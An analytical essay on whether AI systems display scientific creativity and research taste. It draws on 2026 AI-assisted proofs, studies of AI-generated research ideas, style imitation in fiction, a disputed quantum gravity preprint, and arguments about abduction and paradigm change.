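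Most professional mathematicians never solve a famous open problem, and those who do have usually failed at others, so a low success rate would not set AI systems apart from people. But it does mean that AI can't yet reliably solve a particular problem on request, even at great expense.

### Comparison with the rare few

In February 2025, Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that language models had never proved a theorem that anyone cares about. This was a fair challenge at the time, since systems like FunSearch had mostly produced improved constructions that mattered to a few specialists. The unit distance result met that challenge within 15 months, and nobody could make the same claim after September 2026. Wyeth also criticized language models' record in science and writing, which proving theorems does not address.

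On precisely stated problems, AI systems working with experts now match the few people who produce most creative and innovative progress, and arguably surpass them. Mathematicians solved only one Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 26 years before September 2026. This year's best-known human attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, appeared hours after Alpöge's proof. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within about eight hours.

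A good objection to the October results is that AI companies attack hundreds of famous problems and succeed at those that happen to suit machines. The objection is much weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, which people had named for years as a test of advanced AI. Forecasters also thought it was out of reach. According to thezvi, the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in 2035 just before the announcement, and Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days earlier.

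The AI systems' own contribution is harder to judge. Alpöge, a former junior fellow at Harvard, specializes in number theory, the field of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed at the hypothesis in August and succeeded with him in November. By then Anthropic may have had a better model, OpenAI had published its October results, and Alpöge had supplied an approach. Any of these could explain the success. The forced Navier–Stokes proof needed less expert guidance, but it built on years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

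The Millennium problem on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, has two parts. One is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, and the other is to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban published a long series of extremely technical papers that went part of the way toward existence. Edward Witten, a physicist and Fields medalist, said that ten Balabans would have settled existence by the 1990s. In the fall of 2026 there was a claimed AI proof of existence, but not of the mass gap.

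If Witten is right, some famous problems stay open because too few people can do the work, not because nobody has the right idea. The forced Navier–Stokes problem fits this description well. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the strategy, almost nobody else was pursuing it, and OpenAI supplied a lot of labor. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years for one person. An hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of Balaban's, and many agents surely repeated one another, but no university could assemble a comparable effort on one problem.

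Still, Witten was imagining more people like Balaban, so his remark doesn't show that a large number of ordinary people could replace the rare few. AI systems can turn quantity into results because each agent is already very skilled and Lean can reject its mistakes. More attempts can make up for a low $Q$ only if someone or something picks out the good ones. For proofs, a checker does this before anyone has to read the failures.

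The Riemann hypothesis fits Witten's description less well. In March, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A first look at Alpöge's proof suggests that it draws on the full power of two modern theories, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. Someone still had to see that Stepanov's old method could offer a way to approach the problem, and Alpöge appears to have seen much of that himself. A direct test would be to give the same version of Claude only the statement of the hypothesis, without his guidance or anything published after September, and see whether using more agents could make up for the missing idea.

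## Judging which problems and ideas are worth pursuing

When Claude started on the Riemann hypothesis, people had already done most of the judging. Bernhard Riemann had picked out the question, and later mathematicians had established that an answer would matter. Someone who starts a new line of work doesn't have this help, so they need taste to choose a good question, and to discard most of their ideas for answering it, before any result shows whether they chose well.

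In Sinatra and colleagues' model of scientific careers, a project's potential, $p$, is luck. Suppose instead that a physicist with a median $Q$ of 2.5 had good enough taste to consider five possible projects each time and always pick the one with the highest $p$. On the fitted curve, this would roughly triple the typical impact of their papers, giving them an apparent $Q$ of nearly 8, not far from the 10 that about one physicist in 700 reaches. No real scientist can judge this well, but the calculation shows that taste alone could account for much of the difference between an ordinary career and an exceptional one.

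### Choosing the question

In the 1960s, the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi ran the classic study of how people choose problems. They gave 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago two tables, one empty and one holding 27 objects. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them. The psychologists recorded how many objects a student handled, how unusual his choices were, and how long he kept changing the composition before settling on it. They called this behavior problem finding, because nobody had told the students what the drawing should be about.

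Artists and critics then rated the drawings. Students who had explored more before committing themselves tended to make drawings that the judges found more original. In a follow-up about seven years later, many of the 31 had given up art, and those who had scored high on problem finding tended to be the more successful artists, with a correlation of roughly 0.3. With only 31 people, that is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one, so the study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Its lasting contribution is the distinction between finding a problem and solving one.

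In physics, AI models have so far made notable contributions to problems that people found. Andrew Strominger, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, was stuck on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. According to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), he picked it for a visit to OpenAI because several physicists had failed to solve it, but it was understood well enough to state clearly. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. Strominger wasn't sure he could have solved the problem himself.

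In October 2026, Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to work on defining the theory of the weak nuclear force exactly on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for space and time. Martin Lüscher had done this for a simpler kind of force in 1998. Craig proposed a strategy for extending that result, and Astra led the proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University who is usually scathing about AI physics, points out in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never written a paper on lattice theory. So the model let him pursue a problem he judged important but lacked the expertise to solve alone.

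*GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a larger test, with 50 unpublished problems that would each take a world-class expert nearly a day. Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. In several cases the physicists marked its answer wrong and later found the mistake in their own solution. The article adds that models are still worse at choosing an important problem, asking the right question and knowing when to change direction. That may be true, but the test didn't measure those abilities, because the model was given all 50 problems. The two collaborations don't show that models lack taste either, because a physicist chose the problem in both.

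### Rating ideas before anyone has tried them

A fairer test lets models choose which ideas to pursue, then checks how those ideas turn out. The 2024 study whose agent proposed 4,000 ideas per topic came close to this. The agent removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Researchers then rated some of the agent's ideas alongside ideas from 49 human researchers, without knowing which were which, and judged the agent's more novel.

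A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out some of the ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average, could change details of the experiments but not the method, and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

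| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Overall, they fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. The AI ideas finished below the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could easily be chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the difference significant on most measures, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent. It is safe to conclude that the AI ideas lost their early lead.

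Part of the reason is that the agent proposed experiments nobody would pay for. One of its ideas, for making a model's answers suit different cultures, included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer singled out as a potential major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and reviewers marked the paper down for it. The same thing happened to five other AI ideas and to none of the human ones. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, so this explains only a small part of the gap.

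More of it probably comes from how people read proposals. Several reviewers wrote that they were assuming the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that it hadn't, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements they had overlooked before. A fluent proposal benefits from this assumption whether or not it contains a good idea.

The study is just as discouraging about human judges as it is about AI, though it is usually cited against AI. An idea's score before anyone tried it was mostly only weakly related to its score afterwards. The AI ideas that had excited reviewers most even tended to turn out somewhat less exciting. The human ideas kept their average score on three of the four measures, but the reviewers couldn't tell which of them would succeed. The average may have held up because the people who wrote the ideas had filtered them before the review,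 using their experience of what tends to work.

These results may not apply to current models or to the best scientists. The agent ran on a model from 2024. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, because these could be carried out within three months, but most choices in science take much longer to test. The human ideas came from ordinary specialists in the field, who were not selected for a record of choosing well.

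### Models as judges

If even experts rate untested ideas badly, a model might not need to be very good to match them. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model ratings of 1,103 ideas, which came from 293 people and were about two workplace problems and saving water. Three trained people and six language models rated how creative each idea was.

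The models' average rating correlated at 0.50 with the people's average. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, the models and the people would agree on which of two randomly chosen ideas is more creative about two times in three, versus one in two by chance. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for GPT-4.1 mini. Four of the six models were small, cheap versions, so the study is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Disagreement among the three human raters would also lower the correlation, however good the models were.

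A judge of this quality wastes most of the advantage of having many ideas. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of $r$ with the true value of the ideas. If the judge picks its favorite from $n$ ideas, the expected value of that idea, in standard deviations above the average, is

$$r \times m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average height of the best of $n$ random draws from a bell curve. For 1,000 ideas, $m_n$ is about 3.24, so a perfect judge would pick an idea 3.24 standard deviations above average. A judge with $r$ = 0.5 picks one at 1.62, which a perfect judge could find among just 12 ideas. This is generous to the models, because 0.50 is their agreement with other raters, not with how the ideas would turn out.

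Lyu and colleagues also examined how the models rated 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 of them as important, with those related to novelty highest. Nearly all the standards about an idea's social setting, such as whether it was fashionable or came from a well-known brand, fell below the cutoff for importance.

To see whether this affected actual ratings, the researchers took descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and added one sentence of context to some of them. The 1,195 human participants gave higher creativity ratings when the context was included, especially when a product was described as fashionable or as having a prestigious brand, while the models' ratings barely changed.

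That difference between models and people isn't obviously a weakness. A brand name doesn't make an invention more creative. In science, a judge who ignored the laboratory's fame would avoid one of the biases that make citations, and therefore $Q$, hard to interpret. Scientific taste depends on a different kind of context, such as which methods have recently become possible or why earlier attempts failed, and the Kickstarter experiment didn't test whether models use it.

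How much weight models give novelty also depends on what people ask them to do. Novelty dominated their judgments in Lyu and colleagues' study, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which model-written reviews of scientific papers focused on technical validity and gave novelty too little weight compared with expert reviews. The difference most likely comes from the wording of the requests, since asking for a creativity rating draws attention to novelty and asking for a review draws attention to errors. A person with good taste would have to weigh both without being told which matters more.

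Training can improve a model's judgment, at least for one narrow kind of prediction. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two competing methods from AI conference papers had performed better in experiments. Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a tool for looking up papers. It was right 77% of the time on papers published after its original training data ended. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, no better than guessing.

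AI systems can learn to predict which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark, and specialists aren't very good at this themselves. But this is different from knowing which question will matter in ten years. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still lists predicting how an idea will turn out as an open challenge.

Importance is harder to learn because there is no good score to train on. Citation counts are available for millions of papers, but they take years to accumulate and partly reflect fame. A model trained to predict them would learn what researchers in a field already like. It might rank most papers sensibly but still reject the rare one that changes what those researchers think. Such mistakes would barely lower its average accuracy because they would involve so few papers.

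### Fiction

Fiction has no benchmark or experiment. A story succeeds if readers value it, and readers disagree. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty et al., 2024), experienced writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories, some by professionals and some by language models. The professionals' stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories. The researchers also had models apply the tests, and none of the models' verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

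In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates and students of creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. They also prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do the same. In blind comparisons, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages for both style and quality. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favor the human passages. Lay readers had no consistent preference.

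Then the researchers trained a ChatGPT model on each author's complete works. The experts now preferred the AI passages for both faithfulness to the author's style (odds ratio 8.16) and quality (odds ratio 1.87). Lay readers' preferences shifted the same way. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those from the trained models. The median cost was $81 per author.

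AI prose appears to be dull largely because models are usually trained to give helpful answers, which also narrows their range of ideas. A few novels' worth of extra training removed most of the clichés, so the models must already have had the ability to write without them. This result undermines the common explanation that language models can only produce an average of what they have read.

This doesn't show that the trained models match the authors they imitate. The models competed against other writers imitating those authors, not against the award-winning authors themselves. A 450-word passage is too short to show whether a writer can construct a plot or sustain a character over 300 pages. Each model also had its author's entire output to learn from, which the author did not have when starting out.

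Imitating a style does not require the taste needed to create it. When Ernest Hemingway stripped down his sentences in the 1920s, he had to decide that this was worth doing before any readers wanted prose like his. Anyone can now see that the style works, and thousands of people have copied it competently without becoming important writers. In Boden's terms, a new passage in an old style can be historically new as a string of words, but the style, which made its author influential, is not.

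Still, many great writers began by imitating others, and a model that can reproduce 50 styles might combine them into a new one. A model could generate thousands of such styles, but someone would then have to pick out the one worth a whole book. In the 2025 study, people had made all the selections, since prize juries had chosen the 50 authors. A better test would be to ask models for a style of their own and see whether other writers adopted it. That could take decades, as it does with human authors.

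### A theory of quantum gravity

Physics lies between mathematics and fiction, because an experiment can eventually refute a theory but may not be possible for a very long time. This became a practical problem in November 2026, when Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist affiliated with Stanford University who works for OpenAI, posted a preprint proposing a quantum theory of gravity. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, he credits an intensive collaboration with GPT-6 Astra that used about 400 million tokens.

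General relativity describes gravity as the shape of spacetime, and quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. Physicists usually try to combine them by fixing a background spacetime and treating small ripples in it as particles, called gravitons. At high energies, the calculations produce infinities that nobody can remove.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts from a region without a fixed background. The region lies between the light that spreads out from one event and the light that converges on a later one. On the surfaces traced by that light, some of Einstein's equations limit the possible shapes of spacetime. He solves those equations by non-quantum methods, turns the quantities that remain free into quantum ones, and joins neighboring regions by adding up all the possible states of their shared boundary.

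He reports that these sums are finite. For example, when a pair of gravitons is created and annihilated, his method gives a finite answer where the usual approximation gives an infinite one. He also recovers two results that a quantum theory of gravity ought to reproduce. The first is Einstein's equations at low energies, with their first quantum corrections. The second is Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking's formula that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area in suitable units.

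Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist and says the non-quantum part looks sound, but argues that the paper solves none of the major problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s. One problem is that the order of multiplication matters in quantum theory but not in ordinary physics, so the same starting theory can lead to several different quantum theories. Another is that the result must not depend on how we label points in spacetime. He says the paper takes this property as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms.

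He also finds a circular argument in the proof that a region of limited size has a finite number of independent quantum states, a claim the entropy result relies on. The proof assumes that a certain sum over the states, called the trace, is finite, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

Oppenheim then had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each one. They listed 21 and judged that the paper overcomes one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. He admits that he hasn't checked every detail of their work. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that he defends a rival theory, but that doesn't affect whether a proof is circular.

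In the comments under his post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit called the preprint worthless and said that he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail, so there was no reason to spend time on this one. He gave no technical objection, so his verdict is a prediction based on the track record of such papers. 张 (2026), in *AI辅助提出量子引力新框架引争议*, reports that Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, found overlaps with earlier work and no new testable predictions. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought that the preprint made some progress but that a similar paper would have received much less attention before AI. According to Rzeczpospolita, Kajuri also said that the calculations would once have taken years.

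The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but five days after the quantum gravity preprint appeared, physicists still disagreed about whether it was a modest advance or a waste of time. Peer review is also less reliable than a proof checker. *Physics Letters B* published a paper based on an idea from GPT-5 in late 2025, and *Theoretical Physics Slop* reports that Oppenheim examined it and concluded that the idea was wrong.

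Two checks are missing here, one of the mathematics and one against nature. The first may become available, since Craig has already had Astra verify parts of his lattice argument in Lean. On the second, Farmer pointed out in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), five days before the preprint, that a mathematically perfect theory can describe some other universe. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted it to predict something new, and in 1919 astronomers measured starlight bending near the Sun as it had predicted. Chandrasekaran's results are more like the Mercury explanation, because he knew the entropy formula beforehand. A person and a model who work for months toward a known answer may reach it by faulty reasoning that would have led them to a wrong answer if they hadn't known the right one.

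The preprint is also weak evidence about a model's taste, whichever of its critics is right. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports how Chandrasekaran described his way of working in October. He said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges whether the answers matter, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments. If he used the same method here, it was he who decided to revive an approach that had stalled decades ago. That might have been a good decision if the approach had stalled only for lack of skilled labor, but Oppenheim thinks the obstacles are conceptual, and more calculation would not help with those.

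### Noticing what nobody asked about

In all these cases, a person gave the model a task. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested in the essay *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) that this is why models had made so few discoveries despite being trained on so much text. People notice connections while walking or washing dishes, because their brains keep working when they have nothing particular to do. A language model computes nothing until someone prompts it, and people don't prompt it about connections they haven't thought of.

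In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that some medical papers described fish oil as making blood flow more easily, while others described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers and toes. Hardly anyone read both sets of papers. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later supported the idea. A model trained on both literatures has the information it needs to make this connection, but it may never be prompted to do so.

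Gwern's remedy is a loop that runs in the background. Software picks two concepts at random from the model's memory. The model looks for a non-obvious connection between them, and a second model, the critic, judges whether the result is new and worthwhile. Ideas that pass go back into memory, where later rounds can combine them with other concepts. Gwern accepts that nearly all the pairs would produce nothing useful, and calls the cost a tax on innovation.

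The tax could be very high. A million concepts form about 500 billion pairs. If exploring a pair takes 1,000 tokens, exploring them all would take about 500 trillion tokens, nearly 4,000 times what OpenAI's agents used on the Navier–Stokes problem. At the same cost per token, that is well over $10 billion. But the loop would sample pairs instead of trying them all, and computing keeps getting cheaper, so this objection is more about when the loop becomes affordable than whether it can work.

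The critic is a more serious difficulty. Suppose one pair in a million leads to an important idea, and the critic passes every one of those but also one in 1,000 of the rest. It would then pass about 1,000 worthless ideas for each important one. If testing an idea takes 103 hours, as it did in Si and colleagues' study, finding the important one could take someone about 50 years of full-time work. Even this critic would be far better than any judge of ideas discussed so far.

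The 2024 agent is the closest thing to a trial of the loop. It also started from random material, but it stayed within one topic at a time and didn't build on its best ideas. Its ideas lost their early lead when people tried them out, as one would expect from a loop with a poor critic. Google's AI co-scientist also generates hypotheses and ranks them in tournaments, but a scientist sets its goal, so it doesn't test whether a model can find its own questions.

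Since Gwern wrote the essay, models have made major discoveries in mathematics without anything like daydreaming. This weakens the claim that the loop is necessary for discovery in general. It leaves open the narrower claim about unprompted connections, because people had already posed nearly all of those problems. The connection that led to the Riemann proof seems to have come from Alpöge.

Alpöge's example also suggests that random pairing may be a poor imitation of what people do. He was already working intensively on the problem, so he knew what a useful connection would have to achieve. Mathematicians who describe sudden insights usually report weeks of failed work beforehand, and they learn from that work what to look for. A loop that starts each round from two random concepts skips this preparation, so its critic has to judge the value of an answer without having first tried to solve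 the problem.

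## Forming new concepts and explanations

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it has a proof. To do this, he first had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points to a step before the proof, when Turing saw that he could treat a clerk working through a rulebook as a mathematical object. The definition mattered beyond this one theorem because it gave computer science its subject.

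The famous problems that AI systems have helped solve were already defined. It is harder to tell whether these systems can form new concepts like Turing's, partly because nobody has written a checker that distinguishes fruitful definitions from useless ones.

### Three kinds of creativity

Boden divided creative ideas into three kinds. Combination joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists in the early 20th century pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploration finds new possibilities within a framework's existing rules, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformation changes one of those rules, so people can have ideas they could not have had before.

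Boden gives the structure of benzene as one example of transformation. In the early 1860s, chemists thought of carbon molecules as chains. A chain of six carbon atoms joined by single bonds holds 14 hydrogen atoms, but benzene has only six. A chain with enough double and triple bonds could have six, but it would react far more readily than benzene does. In 1865 the German chemist August Kekulé proposed that the chain closes into a ring, and chemists could then draw a class of molecules that their old rules had excluded.

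In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn described how whole fields change. Most of the time, scientists do "normal science", solving puzzles within a framework they all accept, called a paradigm. Some results don't fit the paradigm, and if enough serious misfits accumulate, the field enters a crisis, people propose rival frameworks, and eventually most scientists adopt one. The new framework changes which questions seem worth asking and even what words mean. For example, mass can be converted into energy in Einstein's physics but not in Newton's.

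Kuhn's normal science corresponds mostly to Boden's combination and exploration, and his revolutions correspond to her transformation. The match is loose because Boden was describing ideas, while Kuhn was describing scientific communities that have to be persuaded. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene, for example, changed a rule of chemistry without causing a crisis in the field. Most leading scientists spend their whole careers on normal science, so an AI system that could never start a revolution might still match many of the few people who produce most progress.

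### The argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that language models lack what a revolution requires. Tom Zahavy is a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, one of the company's theorem-proving systems. He builds on a distinction between three kinds of inference by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who illustrated them with a bag of beans:

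- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
- Induction infers a rule from many cases. Every bean drawn from the bag so far has been white, so all the beans in it are probably white.
- Abduction guesses an explanation. Some white beans are lying next to a bag of white beans, so they probably came from it.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. In the bean example, abduction uses a rule that people already know, but Zahavy is interested in cases where the explanation is a new rule. He thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of this kind of abduction. His evidence is how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

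Under Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity, the laws of physics, including the speed of light, are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. The theory doesn't cover acceleration or gravity. In 1907, while writing a review of it, Einstein realized that someone falling off a roof feels no gravity, which he later called his happiest thought. Conversely, inside a closed box accelerating through empty space, the floor rises to meet any object the passenger releases, so everything seems to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are physically equivalent.

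This equivalence principle has consequences that nobody had observed. Suppose the box accelerates upward as fast as objects fall on Earth, and a ray of light crosses its three-meter width. During the hundred-millionth of a second this takes, the floor gets about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ meters closer to the light, less than the width of a proton, so to the passenger the light bends down very slightly. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, it must bend light too. By 1912 Einstein had a theory in which gravity bent light and slowed clocks.

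Einstein then needed mathematics he did not know. His friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, introduced him to the geometry of curved spaces, and together they listed what a full theory had to satisfy. One requirement was that it give Newton's results when gravity is weak and unchanging. Grossmann derived a measure of curvature very close to the right one, but they rejected it because a mistaken assumption about what an unchanging gravitational field looks like led them to think it failed this requirement. In 1913 they published a different set of equations, which Einstein spent two years defending.

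By the summer of 1915, he knew that those equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and couldn't handle rotation. He went back to the idea that the laws should take the same form in all coordinate systems, and submitted four papers in four weeks that November. The third correctly explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth contained the final equations:

$$R_{ik} - \tfrac{1}{2} g_{ik} R = -\kappa T_{ik}$$

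The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it.

Zahavy uses this history to argue against the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of creativity, in which scientists look for the shortest description of their observations, much as a program compresses a file. But Newton's theory already described the observations almost perfectly. The one known anomaly in the planets' motion was that Mercury's orbit turned by an extra 43 seconds of arc per century. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times a century, so the theory was off by roughly one part in 12 million of the angle covered.

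A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to learn from. It might have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet, as astronomers did when they proposed Vulcan. That was a reasonable guess, since the same kind of reasoning had led them to Neptune.

Zahavy thinks a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations, and might find the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. He thinks it could also detect the contradiction between Newton's physics and Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism. But he thinks it could not come up with the equivalence principle, because Einstein did so by imagining what a falling person feels, and a model trained on text has never felt anything.

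Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a system that predicts how an environment will change and lets an agent act in it. He distinguishes this from a video generator, which might show an apple falling only because apples fall in its training videos. An agent in a world model could cut an elevator's cable and see what happens to the passenger. Google DeepMind's Genie is an early example, though he says a useful version would need consistent physics.

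### Whether abduction is missing or only unreliable

Language models make ordinary abductive inferences. A model that reads an error message and guesses which line of code caused it is inferring a cause from a surprising result. Zahavy says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. OpenAI's o3 model solved over three-quarters of a hidden set of the original puzzles in December 2024, more than a year before his paper. He anticipates this objection, replying that the puzzles leave out physical simulation. That may be true, but then his argument is about where a model's hypotheses come from, and models can still perform abduction.

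He also had no experiment in which a model tried and failed to form a deep hypothesis. His case rests on Einstein, and Einstein had richer material than the argument allows. Zahavy's own account of the history mentions Maxwell's theory of fields, Ernst Mach's criticism of absolute motion, the geometry that Grossmann knew, and a description of energy and momentum by the physicist Max von Laue, all of which existed in writing. It also includes the most important clue, which concerns two kinds of mass. Gravitational mass $m_g$ determines how strongly gravity pulls on an object, and inertial mass $m_i$ determines how hard the object is to accelerate. In Newton's theory, an object falls with acceleration

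$$a = \frac{m_g}{m_i}\, g$$

Experiments had shown that gravitational mass $m_g$ and inertial mass $m_i$ were equal to within about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory gave no reason for it. Relative to an observer falling at $g$, a falling object accelerates at $(m_g/m_i - 1)g$, which is zero if the two masses are equal. A physicist could therefore work out that objects float around a falling observer without imagining the sensation. Einstein treated this as a principle that holds for all of physics, including light. That was still a leap, but a much shorter one than from bodily sensation to the laws of gravity.

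The same clue weakens the case against compression. A theory in which the two masses are the same thing is shorter than one that must include their equality as an unexplained coincidence. Zahavy answers that this simplicity was visible only afterwards, and that Einstein's theories became more complicated before they became simpler. This is a good objection to a system that accepts only immediate improvements. But a system could also look for contradictions between theories, which Zahavy thinks a model could find. One such contradiction led Einstein to look for a new theory of gravity.

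Einstein's jump wasn't reliable either. In 1911 he used the equivalence principle to calculate how much the Sun bends starlight, and got half the right value because the principle alone doesn't account for the curvature of space. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström worked from much of the same material and produced a consistent theory of gravity that turned out to be wrong. The best people in a field also produce several candidates by abduction, most of which fail. Language models can clearly generate candidates, but how often they generate a deep one is an open question that Zahavy's argument doesn't settle.

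### Obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had made a related criticism in March 2025 in an essay called *The Einstein AI model*. He expected AI to amount to "yes-men on servers" rather than the country of geniuses in a data center that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted would soon arrive. Wolf had been a top student but found he was an average researcher, because school had rewarded him for giving the expected answer. A discoverer like Copernicus has to doubt what everyone around him accepts. Wolf complained that even the hardest AI exams consisted of questions with known answers, and he wanted tests in which a model had to question its own training data or make a bold proposal from a slight hint.

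One reply is that obedience may not be a permanent feature of the technology, because it comes partly from how companies train their models, as the loss of variety during fine-tuning suggests. Another is that most science is what Kuhn called normal science, which works within an accepted framework, so a large number of AI systems doing excellent but conventional research could still cure many diseases.

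AI systems also solved mathematical problems in 2026 that had no known answers. One model's result on the unit distance problem contradicted Erdős. Earlier that year, GPT-5.4 Pro proved a result about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Erdős had studied such sets in a 1935 paper, and later mathematicians had always translated the question into probability. The model's proof stayed in the language of analysis, an efficient approach that people had overlooked because the usual translation seemed so natural.

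This shows that models can depart from what experts expect, at least in proofs, where a wrong step would ruin the attempt. Wolf also demanded questions nobody had thought to ask. The mathematical results don't meet that demand, because people asked the questions.

### The Einstein test

The most direct way to test whether an AI system could produce a Kuhnian revolution would be to have it repeat a past one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text from before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers would have to train the model from scratch, because they can't reliably remove later physics from a current model.

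The cutoff year determines what such a test measures. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review and used it again in a June 1911 paper. A model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore read about the jump that Zahavy considers impossible for it, and would mostly have to supply the later mathematics. A test of the jump itself would need a cutoff before the review was published.

In December 2025, a group including economists at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with four billion parameters each. The group trained them on 80 billion tokens of old text, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, to study how people thought in the past. Machina Mirabilis was an attempt at the Einstein test. According to Monitor.hr's *Umjetna inteligencija još uvijek ne može sama otkrivati znanstvene zakone*, the model was limited to what people knew in the early 20th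 century and failed to discover relativity or quantum physics. Monitor.hr concludes that AI lacks an understanding of deep laws and the ability to overturn old paradigms.

One failure can't support such a broad conclusion. Models limited to old text are small because there isn't much old text. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 450 times as many as Ranke-4B was trained on. A small model might fail to discover relativity because it can't do algebra. Researchers would first need to check that it could pass a physics exam from 1900 and follow an explanation of special relativity given in the prompt. If it could do both and still never proposed anything like relativity, the failure would be useful evidence about models of that size, but weak evidence about larger ones.

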